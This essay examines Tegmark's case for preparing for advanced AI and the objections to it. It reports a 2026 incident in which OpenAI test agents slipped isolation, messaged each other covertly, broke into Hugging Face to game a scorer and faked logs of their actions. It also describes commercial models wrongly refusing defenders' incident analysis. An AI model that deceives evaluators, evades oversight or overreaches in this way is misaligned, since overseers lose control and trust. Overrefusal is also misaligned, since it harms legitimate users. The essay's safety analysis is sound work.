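# Preparing for advanced AI through safety engineering and deliberate public choice

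## What the proposal says and where it came from

The idea that societies should prepare for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before it arrives, and decide together what they want from it, is nearly as old as the computer. Its fullest popular statement is *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. Tegmark recommends that researchers work out how very capable machines could do harm, and find ways to prevent it, before anyone builds them. He also recommends that people in general, who now ask "what will happen?", instead ask "what do we want?" so that they have goals to plan and work for.

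The book's title refers to the third of three stages of life that Tegmark describes. Bacteria are Life 1.0, because both their bodies and their behaviour evolve. Humans are Life 2.0, because their bodies still evolve but they learn most of their behaviour. Life 3.0 would design both its body and its behaviour. According to Tegmark, many AI researchers in 2017 thought it might arrive within a century.

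Two terms describe the technology at issue. *Transformative AI* is AI that causes rapid and far-reaching change in most parts of society, whether or not it outdoes people at everything. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Neither the definitions nor the worry depends on AI being conscious or malicious. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover* (2015), Tegmark compared humanity to ants whose hill is in a valley that engineers are about to flood for a hydroelectric plant. The engineers have nothing against the ants, but they have other goals and more power.

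The response draws on *safety engineering*, the discipline of working out how a system could cause harm before anyone uses it and designing it to prevent that harm. It also draws on *deliberation*, collective discussion in which people weigh information and reasons before they decide.

### Engineering first, and choosing

In a 2017 Vice interview, *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark said that people could tolerate learning from their accidents with fire, but should not want to learn that way from nuclear weapons or superhuman AI. Some critics consider this scaremongering. Tegmark answers that it is "simply safety engineering", the approach NASA used to put astronauts on the Moon.

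The work Tegmark has in mind ranges from ordinary problems to speculative ones. The ordinary problems include computer crashes and hacking, which are annoying on a laptop but disastrous in a system that flies an aircraft or controls a nuclear arsenal. The more speculative work concerns goals. A very capable machine would have to understand what people want, adopt it as its own goal, and keep that goal as it grew more capable. For example, a passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible might arrive covered in vomit and chased by helicopters, because the car followed the instruction literally. Tegmark said some of these questions might take thirty years to answer, so researchers should start on them now if there is a chance of superintelligence in that time.

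The proposal's case for deliberate public choice begins with career advice. When MIT students ask Tegmark for guidance, he asks where they see themselves in ten years, and he would give a hard time to one who could picture only a cancer ward or a cemetery. Novels and films mostly picture the future of AI just as bleakly, and fear gives people little to cooperate for. Tegmark borrows the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's point that people give something up for a joint venture, whether a marriage or a federation of states, when they can imagine a larger gain from it. *Life 3.0* therefore lays out twelve possible futures for readers to compare. For the same reason, Tegmark told GeekWire in 2017 that people with no idea what they want are less likely to get it.

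Preparing for advanced AI is everyone's business, not just the engineers'. Tegmark told Scientific American that whoever first built superhuman AI would gain huge power over humanity's destiny. Imagining himself in that role, he said he would have this power "without anyone voting for me". Requiring that AI share "our" goals also leaves open whose goals those are. The two halves of the proposal therefore depend on each other, since engineers cannot build a machine to serve goals that nobody has settled, and settling them gains society nothing if its machines do not pursue them.

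Tegmark calls the attitude behind the proposal *mindful optimism*, a phrase he takes from a talk Brynjolfsson gave in 2017. An unconditional optimist expects a good outcome whatever people do, while a mindful optimist expects one if people plan carefully and work for it. A mindful optimist may agree with a pessimist about what will happen if nobody acts, and disagree only about whether acting would help. The position therefore depends on the factual assumptions that planning can change the result, that planners can know enough in time, and that someone will carry out the plan.

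It also sets Tegmark apart from two groups who see no need to worry. Those he calls digital utopians think that digital minds are the natural next step in cosmic evolution and will almost certainly turn out well if people leave them free. He counts Google's co-founder Larry Page among them. Techno-skeptics think superhuman AI is so far off that worrying about it is silly. The AI researcher Andrew Ng likened it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark in 2014 that he was completely sure superhuman AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime.

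In 2017 Tegmark described a race between the power of AI and the wisdom with which people manage it. He thought slowing the growth of AI's power was unrealistic and perhaps undesirable, so he wanted to speed up the growth of wisdom, chiefly by funding more safety research. He used "wisdom" broadly. In the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, he also wanted governments to modernise their laws and settle their conflicts, and societies to share prosperity and agree on some basic ethical standards, before AI makes these things harder.

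### Wiener and Good

Most of the argument was in print by 1960. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, cited a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

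Wiener argued that people may be unable to control such a machine in practice, even if they could fully understand it in principle, because it works faster than they can follow. An off switch does not solve this problem, since the operator may learn too late that something is going wrong. If an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum output, for example, the unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener imagined a worse case, in which a machine learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

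He concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must first make sure that the aim they give it is the one they truly hold, and not merely "a colorful imitation of it". He also concluded that because science moves on a time scale much longer than a career, scientists must use their full imagination to examine where new powers may lead, instead of assuming that faster is better. The first conclusion anticipates both halves of Tegmark's proposal, since people cannot check a machine's purpose against their own desires without knowing what they desire.

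I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, explained why the time to intervene might be very short. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

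Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the year 2000, which did not happen. His proviso about control has held up better, although he did little to develop it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. One can read Tegmark's programme as an attempt to turn Good's proviso into a research field.

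### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

That field barely existed when Tegmark and four others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Tegmark says that a handful of independent thinkers did most of the work on AI risk, and that AI researchers who shared their concern often kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmists. In response, the founders held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and barred journalists from it. They wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working" by getting participants to stop arguing over how worried to be and agree on projects that someone could begin at once.

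The participants produced an open letter that more than 8,000 people eventually signed, including many prominent AI researchers. Its main point was that the field should shift its goal from intelligence of any kind to beneficial intelligence. Its most alarming word was "pitfalls". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) published the accompanying list of research topics in full in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They rejected the label "anti-AI", which some had applied to the agenda, and held that AI researchers have a duty to ensure that the results of their work are beneficial.

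The entrepreneur Elon Musk then pledged $10 million. He had nearly backed out a week before the conference because he feared that a safety programme might give a false sense of security and let reckless researchers press ahead while paying lip service to safety. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the first call for proposals was to distribute $6 million of that sum. The Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, added to it. About 300 teams applied, asking for some $100 million in total. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are*, announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million over three years for work in computer science, law, policy, economics and other fields. Applicants had asked for roughly fourteen times the amount awarded, which suggests that a lack of funds had held the field back at least as much as a lack of interest.

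The second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, had the more ambitious aim of finding out what the AI community agreed on. The organisers gathered opinions from dozens of existing reports, condensed them into a list of principles and sent the list to participants for comment. At the conference, small groups rewrote the list, sometimes producing rival versions of the same principle, and then everyone voted on every version. The organisers kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported. Some popular principles missed that threshold, including a few of Tegmark's favourites. The remaining twenty-three became the Asilomar AI Principles, which more than a thousand AI researchers later signed.

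Three of the principles state the proposal in compressed form:

- **Principle 20** holds that advanced AI could bring a profound change in the history of life on Earth, and that people should plan for it and manage it with care and resources to match.
- **Principle 21** applies the same rule to danger. Planning and mitigation must be in proportion to the *expected impact* of a risk, catastrophic and existential risks above all. Expected impact is ordinarily the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million deaths weighs as much as the certainty of ten thousand. Anyone who accepts this cannot dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is unlikely.
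- **Principle 23** limits what superintelligence may be for. People should build it only to further ethical ideals that command wide agreement, and everyone should benefit from it, not a single state or organisation.

Tegmark concedes that some of the principles sound about as controversial as praise of motherhood. He tests them by considering what it would mean to deny them. For example, calling research on existential risk from AI a total waste contradicts principle 21, and plenty of people called it that in 2017. Still, the principles contain no probabilities, no procedure for discovering which ideals are widely shared, and no penalty for ignoring them. The 90% is also a share of the people the institute invited, so it is decent evidence of agreement among leading researchers but no evidence about the public. Some signatories were uneasy too. In the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled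 AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the computer scientist Dan Weld accepted principle 19, which warns against assuming any upper limit on what AI will be able to do, but thought the focus on superhuman machines distracted from nearer problems such as job loss.

### AI in December 2026

In 2015 Tegmark said that the things people feared did not yet exist, but might in 20, 50 or 100 years. Eleven years later AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In October 2026 "The Mathocalypse", by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. AI systems have also begun to help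 build better AI systems, as Good predicted, though people are still involved. Anthropic, a leading developer, estimated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Wiener's problem is no longer hypothetical either. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026) found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined in breaking into another company's systems during a test that was supposed to isolate them. None of this amounts to superintelligence. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reported that the company's best public model scored 41.3% on an index of real freelance projects, which means that most of its work still fell short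 of a human professional's.

### The main objections

Critics have attacked the proposal at nearly every joint:

- Societies have made most technologies safe by using them, failing and correcting, and those that try to prevent every harm in advance lose both benefits and knowledge.
- Nobody can prepare for a machine whose design nobody yet knows.
- Early rules may fix the wrong problem in place, while concern for the distant future draws attention from harms that are already happening.
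- Engineers can list the ways a rocket may fail because they understand its parts, and nobody understands a trained AI model in that way.
- Limits on risk require probabilities, and for catastrophes without precedent the probabilities are guesses.
- Pictures of a good future mostly reflect the people who draw them, and grand designs for society have a bad history.
- Members of the public know too little about AI to choose well, and whoever organises the discussion can steer them.
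- Competition between companies and between states will decide what happens, whatever people say they want.
- Visible safety work may reassure everyone enough to go faster, as Musk feared.

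## Whether society can afford to learn from its mistakes

Most technologies became reasonably safe only after they had hurt many people. People introduced fire extinguishers, fire alarms and fire brigades after many houses had burned down, and seat belts and airbags after many car crashes. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark accepts this way of learning for fire but not for superhuman AI. He rejects it when a single accident could outweigh all of a technology's benefits.

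The argument has five steps:

1. People have made most technologies safe by having accidents and then correcting what caused them.
2. That method works only if someone comes through each accident able to make the correction.
3. Some technologies are powerful enough to cause an *irrecoverable failure*, one after which those affected cannot correct the mistake.
4. Advanced AI may become such a technology.
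5. People should therefore make advanced AI safe before its first serious accident.

People mostly disagree about whether AI could cause an irrecoverable failure. Few people dispute the history, and nuclear arsenals make it easy to accept that such failures are possible. The conclusion also depends on whether people can do useful safety work on a machine that does not exist yet, and many critics think they can't.

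The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a stronger version of the argument fifteen years before Tegmark. *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An *existential risk* is global and terminal, which means it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom argued that people learned their attitudes to danger from long experience with wild animals, poisonous food, car accidents, epidemics and world wars, all of which left survivors who could learn from them. He concluded that the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it "is unworkable" for existential risks. These risks, he argued, require foresight and a willingness to accept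 the moral and economic costs of preventive action.

Bostrom's threshold is much higher than Tegmark's. An AI accident could kill millions of people, outweighing whatever good the technology had done, and still leave survivors able to learn from it. Bostrom's argument does not apply to such an accident, though waiting for one would be a terrible way to learn.

### How fast learning must lower the risk

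Suppose that each trial of a technology carries a 1% chance of irrecoverable failure, and that nobody learns from the trials that go well. The chance of surviving 100 trials is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, and with enough trials it falls to nearly zero.

Now suppose that people learn enough from each trial to cut the next one's risk by a tenth. The second trial carries a risk of 0.9%, the third 0.81%, and so on. These risks never add up to more than 10%, and the chance of surviving every trial levels off near 90%, however many follow. In general, if the first trial has risk *p* and each later trial's risk is lower than the last by a fraction *r*, the risks add up to *p*/*r*. If *p* is small, the chance of surviving them all is about *e* to the power of −*p*/*r*.

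| Effect of each trial on the next one's risk | Survival over 100 trials | Survival over any number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1% | 18% | 0% |
| No change | 37% | 0% |
| Falls by 1% | 53% | 37% |
| Falls by 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Falls by 50% | 98% | 98% |

All the rows start from a risk of 1%. If the first trial's risk were 10%, learning that reduced the risk by a tenth after each trial would leave only about a 36% chance of survival. So people who trust trial and error and people who fear it can agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how large the risk is at first or how fast learning lowers it.

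The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out two difficulties. First, no one can learn from an irrecoverable failure, so the lessons have to come from smaller accidents and near misses, which help only if they resemble it. Second, AI developers build a more capable system each time instead of repeating the same trial, and the added capability may raise the risk while experience lowers it.

### The case for trial and error

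The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed the demand, common among regulators and environmental campaigners of the time, that nobody introduce a new substance or machine without first showing that it is safe, which he called "trial without error". Nobody can know how a new thing will behave until someone tries it, so a rule that allows only trials known to be safe allows hardly any. It also prevents the errors from which people would have learned how to make the thing safe.

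Preventing a trial can also lead to deaths, because the same trial usually brings both harm and benefit. Wildavsky's example was jogging, which makes a heart attack more likely during the run but less likely over a lifetime. A jogger cannot get the long-term benefit without accepting the immediate risk. Similarly, a regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects the patients it would have harmed, but those it would have saved die. If the regulator approved the drug instead, only the patients it harmed would be likely to complain.

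Wildavsky contrasted *anticipation*, which means preventing a specific harm before it happens, with *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm, recover and learn, whatever its source. People who rely on anticipation have to guess which of countless imaginable dangers are real. They will guess wrong about most of them, and will have already spent their money when a danger nobody imagined turns up. Resilience depends on things that help against almost any danger, such as wealth, knowledge, good communications and spare capacity. Wildavsky thought anticipation suited dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent, and he recommended leaning towards resilience everywhere else. Nobody can predict advanced AI well, so his rule favours resilience.

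Wildavsky also knew the philosopher Robert Goodin's objection, made about nuclear power, that trial and error is appropriate only where people have good reason to believe the errors will be small. He answered that trials should be small and spread out, so that their errors stay small and give early warning of anything worse. That is a good answer for a drug, which doctors can give to a hundred patients before they give it to a million. It is less clearly a good answer for superintelligence. Developers do build weaker systems first, but this helps only if the weaker systems fail in the same ways as the stronger ones.

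The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who have this worry misunderstand engineering. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that engineers develop AI as they do any other technology, step by step, designing it to meet several requirements at once, testing it before use, and continually adjusting it for safety. He found it incoherent to imagine people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine yet stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. In support, he cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" but just call it "building bridges." Russell, however, meant the remark as a criticism of AI researchers. He wanted them to treat safety as part of their job, as bridge builders do, and thought they did not yet do so.

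According to Pinker, Americans became 96% less likely to die in a car accident over the twentieth century, 99% less likely to die in a plane crash and 95% less likely to die at work. These gains are impressive, but a fall of 96% in a century is only about 3% a year. If the risk of an irrecoverable disaster started at 1% a year and fell at that rate, the chance of avoiding disaster for good would be about 73%, which is poor odds for a civilisation.

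The best-known recent version of the case comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations adopt AI slowly and that the way they adopt it is a protection. A system has to perform well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down at once and redesign it, long before it could threaten anybody's survival.

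Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm by acting against the intent of its developers or users, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero, and that researchers may be able to find out whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. The risk of nuclear war is different, since no amount of observation is likely to remove the uncertainty.

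Bostrom had considered such a case. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to decide using the best estimate they have. His position is closer to Tegmark's than it looks. If research can settle whether a danger is real, that is a reason to do the research before the test, which is more or less what Tegmark asks for.

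Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Tegmark about restrictions. They want resilience, and many of the measures they propose would be acceptable to him: early warning systems, compulsory reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. But they also favour competition between developers and the open release of models, so that defenders everywhere have good tools, and they admit that competition and open release might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a single leak would undo them.

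*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restrictions based on expected harms need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harms that have happened, especially where resilience could work instead. Its precedent is the internet. Self-spreading malicious programs caused billions of dollars of damage, and defenders responded with better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this was not painless, and that at one point 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience against AI, which is awkward for their case because resilience can't protect anyone until it has been funded. Even then, it can make a failure less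 likely to become irrecoverable, but by definition it can't help after that has happened.

### Whether lessons from weaker systems carry over

*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not show that AI is like past technologies, since a very unusual technology could also start slowly. The reply still agrees with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy rather than siding with Tegmark, but for the opposite reason to theirs. It argues that because AI is so unusual, a country cannot safely slow its own defences while its adversaries speed up.

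Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on the control of superhuman AI for over two decades, raise a deeper objection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can experiment as much as they like before an AI system is able to overpower humanity, but that after that point their methods must work on the first attempt, because a failure would leave no chance to try again.

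Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons why success with weaker AI systems may not carry over to stronger ones. A weak system may do as people ask because it has no better option, and no test can safely give it a real opportunity to take control. Methods that depend on people checking a system's work become unreliable when people can no longer follow that work. Developers also train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict what will change. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers understand the physics and test the probe thoroughly on the ground, but they still lose probes because space differs from the test chamber in some way they overlooked, and nobody can go up to make repairs.

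They doubt that *r* in the calculation above means much across the gap. A thousand lessons might nearly eliminate familiar failures without changing the risk of the first unfamiliar one.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, agreed that people must get the first critical attempt right but rejected the claim that they can learn little beforehand. Weaker systems can show many of the same problems, so researchers can try remedies on them and see which ones fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that people trying to catch a deceptive system have advantages of their own, since they can examine its internals and use other AI systems to help. The strength of these replies depends on how similar one generation of systems is to the next, and on whether developers notice problems in the earlier generation.

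### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could hack, and OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The 700 or so agents that joined the attack came from this group.

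Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The scorer did not check their methods, and the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined in anyway, while others refused.

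The accident did fairly little harm, and OpenAI changed a good deal in response. The agents obtained some private data and extensive access to Hugging Face's systems, but both companies recovered. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes delayed the company's research, and they are the kind of response Wildavsky would have hoped to see.

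The weeks before the attack are harder to reconcile with his view. By OpenAI's account, an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and a team at the company noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. Security staff fixed the vulnerability they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its agents until 20 July.

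This was close to Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip robot. As they had predicted, a system pursued its instructions too literally in a setting where little seemed to be at stake, but for about two months nobody shut it down and redesigned it. Their 2025 essay also argued that agents trained to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the open-ended real world. It gave the example of a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI uses the same example to explain what its agents did in July, but those agents were both ineffective and dangerous.

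The incident also weakens Pinker's assurance that engineers test a technology before they use it, because OpenAI's test itself did the harm. The company already had safeguards on its public products but had not applied them to the test. It later found that the instructions and software surrounding those products could make its agents over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

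The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor better on resilience. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safety rules blocked the requests because they did not distinguish between investigating an attack and carrying one out, so the staff switched to an openly available model that they could run on their own computers. The restrictions on the commercial models had hindered the defenders but not the attackers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reported that more than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to develop open security tools, although it considered the alliance mostly a lobbying effort.

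The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used "normal accident" for failures that are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. The label fits, but it is less reassuring than "normal" sounds, because Perrow concluded that society should give up technologies, such as nuclear power, in which these accidents could be catastrophic.

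#### Did it work as a warning shot?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning a limited failure that reveals a danger while people can still correct it. To learn from such a failure, people have to hear about it, find out why it happened and change something.

People heard about this incident because the two companies chose to disclose it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that none of the policies for managing risks from the most advanced models would have required anyone to inform the public, or even the government. Arnold and Llerena (2026) made the same point in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and called for better rules on sharing information. Flying became safe through trial and error with the help of investigators who could demand evidence after a crash, but AI has no investigators with equivalent powers.

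METR's inquiry at OpenAI shows how far AI is from having a system of independent incident investigation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company set the questions and the dates and could remove confidential information. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. But they could not assess the company's safeguards or its proposed fixes, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Readers on the forum LessWrong complained that the inquiry was too small and too narrow, and one wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have. METR itself wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to open the most serious ones to outside researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face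 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026).

The response outside the company was more mixed. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation* (2026) reported that members of Congress had demanded urgent action. But *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) identified many incidents over the previous nine months that should have served as warnings, starting with a Chinese state hacking group's use of Claude in 2025, and found that people had ignored nearly all of them. A commentary in Lawfare accepted that the break-in was real but argued that OpenAI had turned it into an advertisement for the power of its models.

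Whether the lesson will last is also uncertain. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, and it warns that future incidents may look different.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, doubts that the next warning will be as clear. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that the incident felt to her more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is an impression that no one has a way to measure. Her doubt about the next warning has a more concrete basis, since some agents had learned to fake parts of the record of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators examined contained such fakes.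 In his summary of the inquiry (2026), Greenblatt describes the ones they saw as small tests that were easy to notice, and says that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They were trying to fool the scorer, but the same tricks would work on a human reader, and Cotra thinks that agents intent on hiding from people could have covered their tracks much better.

If so, trial and error may become less reliable as AI improves, because developers cannot correct failures they do not see. The gap Yudkowsky and Soares describe would then open gradually, well before any system could overpower humanity. The investigators could reconstruct the July attack largely because the agents had reasoned and written to one another in ordinary language. Greenblatt warned in Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that future models might not do so.

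## Whether one can prepare for a technology before it exists

People have to know something about a machine to make it safe before its first serious accident. In 2017 Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, thought that research on the safety of superintelligence was premature while its form was unknown. Tegmark gave his usual reply that some of the answers might take decades to find.

Both could be right, because only some questions about control depend on how a machine works. Wiener could see in 1960 that any machine pursuing a goal will cause trouble if its owner states the goal badly. But nobody could have studied how to catch deception in a language model's written reasoning before language models wrote out their reasoning. Tegmark's reply is a good reason to start early on questions like Wiener's, but it doesn't show how to start on the others.

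Andrew Ng compared preventing evil AI to dealing with overpopulation on Mars because he thought both problems were too far off to work on productively. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from 2015, he said that colonists might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, but that working on it today wasn't productive. In a longer extract in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI), he spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years and admitted that he did not know. He did worry about jobs, and Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that he expected advanced robots to put people out of work. Stuart Russell later answered in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

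Neither LeCun nor Ng has changed his conclusion. Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that there were "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" about AI (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng*). LeCun, who has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames the recent incidents with rogue agents on leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their models (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*).

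But LeCun's reasons have shifted. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported his remarks in Seoul that October. He said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. The jet comparison comes close to an argument for Tegmark's programme, because engineers made jets safe by working out how they could fail. The remark about sandboxes has the same weakness, since building a sandbox that doesn't leak is safety work. A leak also doesn't explain why hundreds of agents went through it to attack another company.

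AI progress has weakened Ng's objection more than LeCun's. Researchers can now study a machine that cheats its examiners instead of having to imagine one. But LeCun still doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and thinks it will take a new kind of system that understands the physical world. If he is right, the form of superintelligence remains unknown and some of today's safety research will not apply to it. He also said in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Those exceptions are important because an AI would need these skills most to design its successor.

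### How an "if" turns into a "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that arguments about future technology often begin a sentence with a possibility and end it by treating that possibility as a fact. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) wrote about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, and about ethicists who debated whether it would make people immortal or let machines read their thoughts. A typical argument began with an "if" clause about something that might conceivably happen, followed by a "then" clause about a consequence that demanded attention now.

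One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. It is fair to say that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts shortened this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. But one would first want to know whether the research could succeed within any relevant period, and the shorter version leaves this out.

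Nordmann contrasted this with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than beginning with an ethics for life under water. He considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and thought his colleagues were wasting it on remote possibilities while neglecting technologies already in use. For example, surgeons were implanting electrodes that changed patients' moods, but these received less attention than imaginary mind-reading machines.

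Human-level AI was one of Nordmann's examples of an incredible future. Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without it was making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann objected that this reversed the burden of proof, since failing to show that something is impossible gives no reason to prepare for it. Twenty years later, Bostrom's claim looks cautious, and human-level AI looks like a poor example of an incredible future. But Nordmann's point about the burden of proof still holds, because Bostrom's reasoning would also have justified preparing for many things that never happened.

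Tegmark's argument can avoid the slide from "if" to "then" by stating the probability. A one-in-ten chance of superintelligence within thirty years could justify some research without anyone treating it as certain. The difficulty is justifying the one-in-ten figure. Nordmann was scathing about people who extrapolate from a short run of progress. Patients using brain implants to spell out words went from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 four years later, and according to the minutes of one workshop, they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. They did not, but the forecast was less foolish than it looked, since a team at Stanford reached 62 words a minute in 2023, a bit over a third of the pace of conversation.

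*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a much older extrapolation by the historian Henry Adams, who concluded from the doubling of coal output that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements over whether AI will transform society are mostly about how history works, and that technical knowledge cannot settle them. They also see a danger in *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops and shapes society largely regardless of what people choose. If companies believe that transformative AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it first, so their belief helps bring it about.

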